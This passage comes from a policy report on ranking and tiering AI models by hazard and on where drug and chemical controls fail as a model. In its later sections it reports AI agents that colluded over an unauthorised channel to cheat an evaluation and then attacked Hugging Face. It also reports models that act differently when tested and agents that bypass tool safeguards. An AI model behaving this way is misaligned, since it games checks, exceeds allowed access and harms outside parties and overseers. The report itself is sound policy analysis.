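Fable ranks first here, but GLM-5.2 would lead if Fable's chance of serious misuse were 1% instead of 2%. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability to within one percentage point. Tiers change less with such errors than the order does. If one tier covered everything from $10 million to $1 billion, it would include Mythos Preview, Fable and GLM-5.2 whether Fable's chance was 1% or 2%, and the small model would be far below it.

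Caputo and colleagues accept that some harms won't fit this method. The severity of loss of control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and damage to fundamental rights may never be quantifiable. For these harms, they would use detailed scenarios and base the tiers on how much of a scenario has come true. They would use capability tests only where scenarios don't work either. They would also leave benefits out of the tiers until researchers can measure them well enough to compare them with harms.

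The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) counts benefits from the start. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American organisation backed by former Google head Eric Schmidt, developed it with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. According to Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI*, the developers worried that the risk categories in the draft EU AI Act were too rigid and ignored benefits.

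The framework has ten categories of harm and ten matching categories of benefit. A regulator can score each harm from 1 to 5 on each of four severity factors, such as how many groups it affects and how long it lasts, and four likelihood factors. The regulator then divides each total by its maximum of 20 and multiplies the two results. A harm with 16 points for severity and 10 for likelihood gets 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. SCSP warns that a score of 4 doesn't mean exactly twice as much as a 2, but this calculation treats it as if it did.

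Averaging can also make a serious harm look minor. The physical injury category lists five kinds of harm. If a model scores 0.8 on one and the minimum of 0.04 on the other four, its average is only about 0.19. SCSP offers weighted averages as an alternative and recognises that a single harm can be enough to make a use highly consequential. A regulator who wanted to catch catastrophic misuse would have to rely on that exception.

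SCSP leaves regulators to decide how to compare harms with benefits. A regulator might ask whether any harm passes a threshold, whether total harm exceeds total benefit, or whether one benefit is so great that it outweighs everything else. These tests can give opposite answers about the same use. That is tolerable because the framework only picks out uses, harmful or beneficial, that deserve a regulator's attention. The framework classifies individual uses of AI, but anyone publishing a model's weights has to consider all its uses at once. Caputo and colleagues' tiers are therefore better suited to decisions about releasing a model, and SCSP's lists of benefits would be more useful in the separate judgement that follows.

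A government cannot work out from either approach where to spend money first. Cox (2009) showed in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a list of priorities can waste resources when one measure affects several risks. For example, faster software updates at hospitals would reduce the harm from Mythos Preview, Fable and GLM-5.2, so they might be a better investment than any measure aimed only at the top-ranked model.

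### When a ranking is stable

Two of the six possible comparisons don't depend on the combining rule. Fable is as potent as Mythos Preview and more accessible, so it ranks at least as high under any rule in which more potency or more access never lowers a model's position. GLM-5.2 ranks at least as high as the small model for the same reason. In the other four pairs, one model is more potent and the other more accessible, so the order depends on how much weight the rule gives each step in potency or access.

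Fable is one step above GLM-5.2 in potency and two steps below it in access. If each potency step means ten times the harm, GLM-5.2 ranks as more hazardous once each access step means more than about 3.2 times as many users, because 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10. An access step probably more than doubles the total number of users, since Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and Fable to the general public. But most of Fable's users can't reach its most dangerous abilities. Evaluators should estimate how many people could reach a model's dangerous abilities, which depends on how well the safeguards work, rather than how many have accounts.

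Evaluators should also test the order across the whole range of plausible scores. If GLM-5.2's potency is 3, an access step would have to mean more than ten times as many users before GLM-5.2 ranked above Fable. If evaluators can't say whether its potency is 3 or 4, or whether an access step multiplies the number of users by 2 or 5, they should report that the two models can't be ranked. This is more useful than a score with a decimal place because it shows which measurement would settle the order.

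A model's ranking is valid only while the access it assumes stays the same. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing a released model when someone discovers a new jailbreak, when a dangerous new group appears or when new techniques make the model more capable. A theft of weights or a government order should also prompt reassessment. The potency scale also needs fixed reference points, or a model's score can fall just because a competitor has released a better model.

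Sorting models into tiers takes less precision than ranking them, as long as the models aren't close to a boundary. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer to each boundary so that a borderline model goes into the higher tier. The buffer would be wider where measurements are poor and where the possible harm is greater. If the boundary were $250 million in expected harm and the buffer were $100 million, Fable ($200 million) and GLM-5.2 ($150 million) would go into the higher tier. Mythos Preview ($100 million) would stay in the lower tier until its access restrictions failed.

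## Where the comparison with drugs and chemicals fails

A safety buffer can make up for an imprecise score, but not for a tier whose controls don't work. Controls on drugs and chemicals rely on substances running out, keeping the same properties for years, and doing no harm until someone uses or spills them. AI models differ on these points and several others, though some of the differences are smaller than they look.

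### Copies that nobody can recall

People can use a gram of heroin only once. If police seize a kilogram, dealers have a kilogram less to sell until someone makes more. But model weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so police could seize a thousand copies of a published model without reducing the supply.

Tse and colleagues call the result an asymmetry, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release therefore matters more. After one of OpenAI's internal research models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted its own researchers' access, according to its update (OpenAI, 2026). If the weights had been public, OpenAI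 could have done this only to its own copy.

Published models also change as they spread. According to Toh and Jain, public repositories host millions of models, many of them altered or merged versions of a fairly small number of originals. A drug company can use batch numbers to recall contaminated tablets, but the developer of an original model often doesn't know which altered versions exist, and has no way to repair them.

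But recipes for drugs and explosives spread too, and governments have coped with that for decades. They can't withdraw instructions for making methamphetamine, so they control the ingredients. For a large AI model, the closest equivalent is the hardware it runs on, which is one reason to regulate hosting companies.

The comparison with drugs and chemicals is weaker for small models that run on a personal computer. Computers are much harder to restrict than pseudoephedrine because people need them for many other things. Someone following a drug recipe also needs equipment and some skill for every batch, whereas a model can do much of the work itself.

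Some published models do become less dangerous over time. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as defenders repair those flaws, but its knowledge of biology doesn't become less useful in the same way.

### Potency that depends on the test

Fentanyl will be as potent in ten years as it is today, but a model's potency can change even if its weights don't, because it depends on how much computing power people use to run the model.

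AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured this by varying the number of tokens a model could use on each hacking task. The researchers measured a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimated the longest task a model could complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

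The larger budget of 50 million tokens would cost about $43 at the price AISI used for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about $85 per 100 million tokens. In another study, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

The benefit of extra computing varies by subject. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A hacking score is therefore probably less stable than a score for medical advice.

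Tools and further training also change the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a test setup unless it states how the testers ran the model. Even a model's name can be ambiguous, because it can cover more than one version. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month after the launch. With so few attempts, that improvement could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

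Some models can also recognise a test and act differently, which makes it harder to test how they tend to behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a partial solution, running a new model on realistic conversations before launch. For OpenAI's GPT-5 series, this predicted misbehaviour better than the usual tests did, and the models showed much less awareness of being tested. The method estimates what a model will do for ordinary users but doesn't measure the most an attacker could get from it.

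Drug law has faced a similar problem. Federal law distinguishes hemp from other cannabis by its THC concentration. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a new definition from Congress, due to take effect in November, that counts total THC instead of only delta-9 THC. The total includes an acid in the raw plant that turns into delta-9 THC when heated. The new definition therefore measures how much THC a user can get out of a product, much as evaluators estimate a model's extractable capability.

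An AI tier could likewise state the conditions behind it, including the model's version, the tools, the token limit and the date. Some developers already consider some of these conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that tests its models with tools a particular attacker might add, although the reviewers gave it only 25% for explaining how it accounts for later improvements. A tier with stated conditions would still go out of date as computing gets cheaper, but regulators would know which test to repeat.

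### One model with thousands of uses

A scheduled drug typically has a few medical uses, whereas a general-purpose AI model can write software, translate letters and teach algebra. A tier based on the model's most dangerous use therefore restricts all its other uses. If 1% of requests to a model concern hacking, closing the model to the public to stop them also blocks the other 99%.

Chemicals are closer to AI in this respect. Chlorine has many legitimate uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion permits them. A company that hosts a model can similarly restrict its use only in dangerous areas, as Anthropic does with Fable.

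Within one area, however, harmful and helpful requests can look the same. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. The model's cyber safeguards got in the way until OpenAI let the researchers use it without them, which METR called crucial to its work. Most people investigating an attack can't get a developer to lift the safeguards for them.

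Scoring each subject area separately helps less when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the weights can only be released whole. The separate scores then mainly help the developer identify which ability makes the model too dangerous to publish. Filtering a subject out of the training data beforehand could help, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that further training may partly restore what the filtering removed.

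### Harmless parts that combine

Two tools that each deserve a low tier can be dangerous together. On 31 July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief about AI agents that operate biological tools. An agent can plan a task, use other software and carry out many steps without further instructions.

Many advanced biological tools are hard for beginners because a user has to choose the right tool, format the data, write small programs and interpret the results. The Forum expects agents to take over much of this work, which would make existing tools easier to use without any advance in biology. The Forum cites a RAND assessment in which agents could already choose and run several biological tools at a basic level.

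The Forum is also concerned that agents could help experts do more harm than they can now, by searching many more possible designs or connecting several tools in one process. Agents might also reconstruct a restricted tool from scientific papers and public software. If so, withholding the original would give less protection than NTI assumes in its access levels.

The brief cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into a biological tool. A tool's own safeguards therefore can't justify a low tier unless evaluators have tested them against an agent. The brief calls its findings preliminary, and much of it concerns what agents may be able to do. It doesn't estimate how many more people could cause serious harm.

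Chemical law deals with dangerous combinations by listing precursors such as acetone, which is harmless enough to sell as nail polish remover. Chemists know which ingredients a given reaction needs, and a new product rarely changes that. But a new AI agent can make hundreds of existing biological tools easier to misuse on the day it comes out.

Testing every combination of tools and AI agents would be impossible. The Global Risk Index found 1,131 biological tools, which gives 639,015 possible pairs before counting any agents. It is more practical to test the most worrying tools with the best agent available, then repeat the test when a much better agent appears.

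Governments can also control a step that many combinations have in common. Precursor laws work best where there are few manufacturers to watch. In biology, the Forum points to companies that make DNA to order, since an attacker may need physical material whichever tools produced the design. Recent tests found that improved screening software could detect some, though not all, dangerous sequences that AI had rewritten or that someone had split into pieces. This is encouraging, but an attack on computer systems has no comparable physical step.

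### Lists that change more slowly than models

According to the Drug Enforcement and Policy Center's *Timeline of Federal Marijuana Rescheduling 2022-2026* (2026), President Biden asked in October 2022 for a review of how cannabis is scheduled. Officials took three and a half years to move some cannabis to a less restrictive schedule, and they have not yet decided on the rest.

AI models change much faster than drugs and chemicals do. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, it would grow nearly 500-fold in three and a half years. The rate is uncertain, since AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months just three months earlier, and its later work found faster growth when models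 could use more tokens.

Cannabis is an unusually contentious drug, and drug law can change faster when necessary. GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026) covers the work of public laboratories, which have to identify the new substances that keep appearing on the market. Emergency orders and class-wide rules, like the one for fentanyl variants, let officials act before they have studied each compound.

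A class-wide rule for AI could cover a listed model and every version derived from it. It would restrict some harmless versions, such as one a user had trained to write poetry, so there should be a quick way to exempt them. Class-wide rules should also be used only to restrict models, not to clear them. If a regulator had cleared a whole family of models after testing GLM-5.2, the clearance would have covered the more dangerous GLM-5.3.

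Reclassification could also be automatic. Toh and Jain would let regulators provisionally place a system one tier higher until its developer supplies evidence of safety. A regulator could also set a test score that immediately moves a model into a stricter tier, then give officials 90 days to confirm or reverse the change. A slow review normally favours whoever benefits from the existing tier, but under this arrangement the developer would have a reason to hurry.

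A trigger's reliability depends on its test. A developer could keep a model's score low by giving it too few tokens, so the rule would need to set a minimum token budget. The rule would also need a new test once most new models passed the old one. Even a reliable trigger has to take effect before the developer publishes the weights.

### Harm without a malicious user

Drug and chemical controls mostly try to keep dangerous substances away from people who would misuse them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company without being asked to. Almost all the agents were copies of a model that the public couldn't use.

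To test how well several models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, most of them meant to work separately and without internet access. Many got tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. METR found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered how to communicate through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

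The agents' main aim appears to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat on it. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined it anyway. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they still obtained some private data and gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described the incident as evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

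About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used that model, according to the company's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop. The model would have had the lowest possible score on a scale of public access, so multiplying potency by access would have ranked it no higher than a small, old open-weight model.

METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, used data the company supplied, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, which sometimes made mistakes. But OpenAI's own account agrees with METR's on the main events, and the company had little reason to exaggerate them.

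A defender of restricted access could answer that the agents were running without normal safeguards. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the evaluation, as testers often must to find out what a model can do. METR didn't assess whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This supports strong safeguards. But the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol has those classifiers, so a restricted model may run with fewer safeguards than a public one.

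OpenAI's case wasn't unique. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI ran 122 hacking evaluations in late July and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. The Mythos 5 model in those tests had no safety filters. AISI is a government safety institute, so few users could pass stricter vetting than AISI could. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

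Chemicals also cause harm without a malicious user, which is why the American chemical site programme covered accidental leaks as well as theft. But while chlorine escapes through a valve that is already broken, an AI agent can search for a way out, trying one route after another until something works. Its containment therefore has to withstand a skilled attack from inside.

A hazard scale therefore needs to record what a model can access, such as the internet, passwords and other agents, as well as how many people can use the model. The model's own access matters even if almost nobody can use it. Restricting public access still has some value, because it means someone can stop the model. OpenAI could shut down its research model, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open-weight model with the same tendencies. OpenAI expects many models from outside the company, including open-source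 ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

### Which controls still work

Retail limits and fixed lists of substances don't transfer well to AI models. The general purpose criterion transfers better because it needs neither a list nor a stable measure of potency. But it depends on a person's intent, so it may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI intended.

The comparison still holds, despite all six differences, for duties that begin with possession, such as registration and secure storage for makers of Schedule II drugs. Similar duties for AI developers would apply while one company still held the only copies of a model, and would cover every use of it, including internal tests. They could also require new tests whenever the model or its tools changed. Existing rules can leave out this stage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging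 Face breach* reported that European incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that caused most of the damage in the breach.

The requirement for evidence before release also makes sense for AI models. A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes that developers demonstrate safety before releasing open weights. The case for this is stronger for weights than for medicines, because a company can recall a medicine but can't reverse the publication of weights. The evidence would have to cover altered copies of the model, new tools and larger computing budgets, as well as what the model might do without a malicious user.

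Prompt reporting, like Europe's 24-hour rule for explosives precursors, is useful even when a model is in the wrong tier. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was. A duty to tell an outside body would have given someone else a chance to make the connection six weeks before the attack.

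All these duties depend on a company that holds the model or sees how people use it. When someone runs published weights on a private computer, there is no such company, and the main protection left is to make the targets harder to attack.
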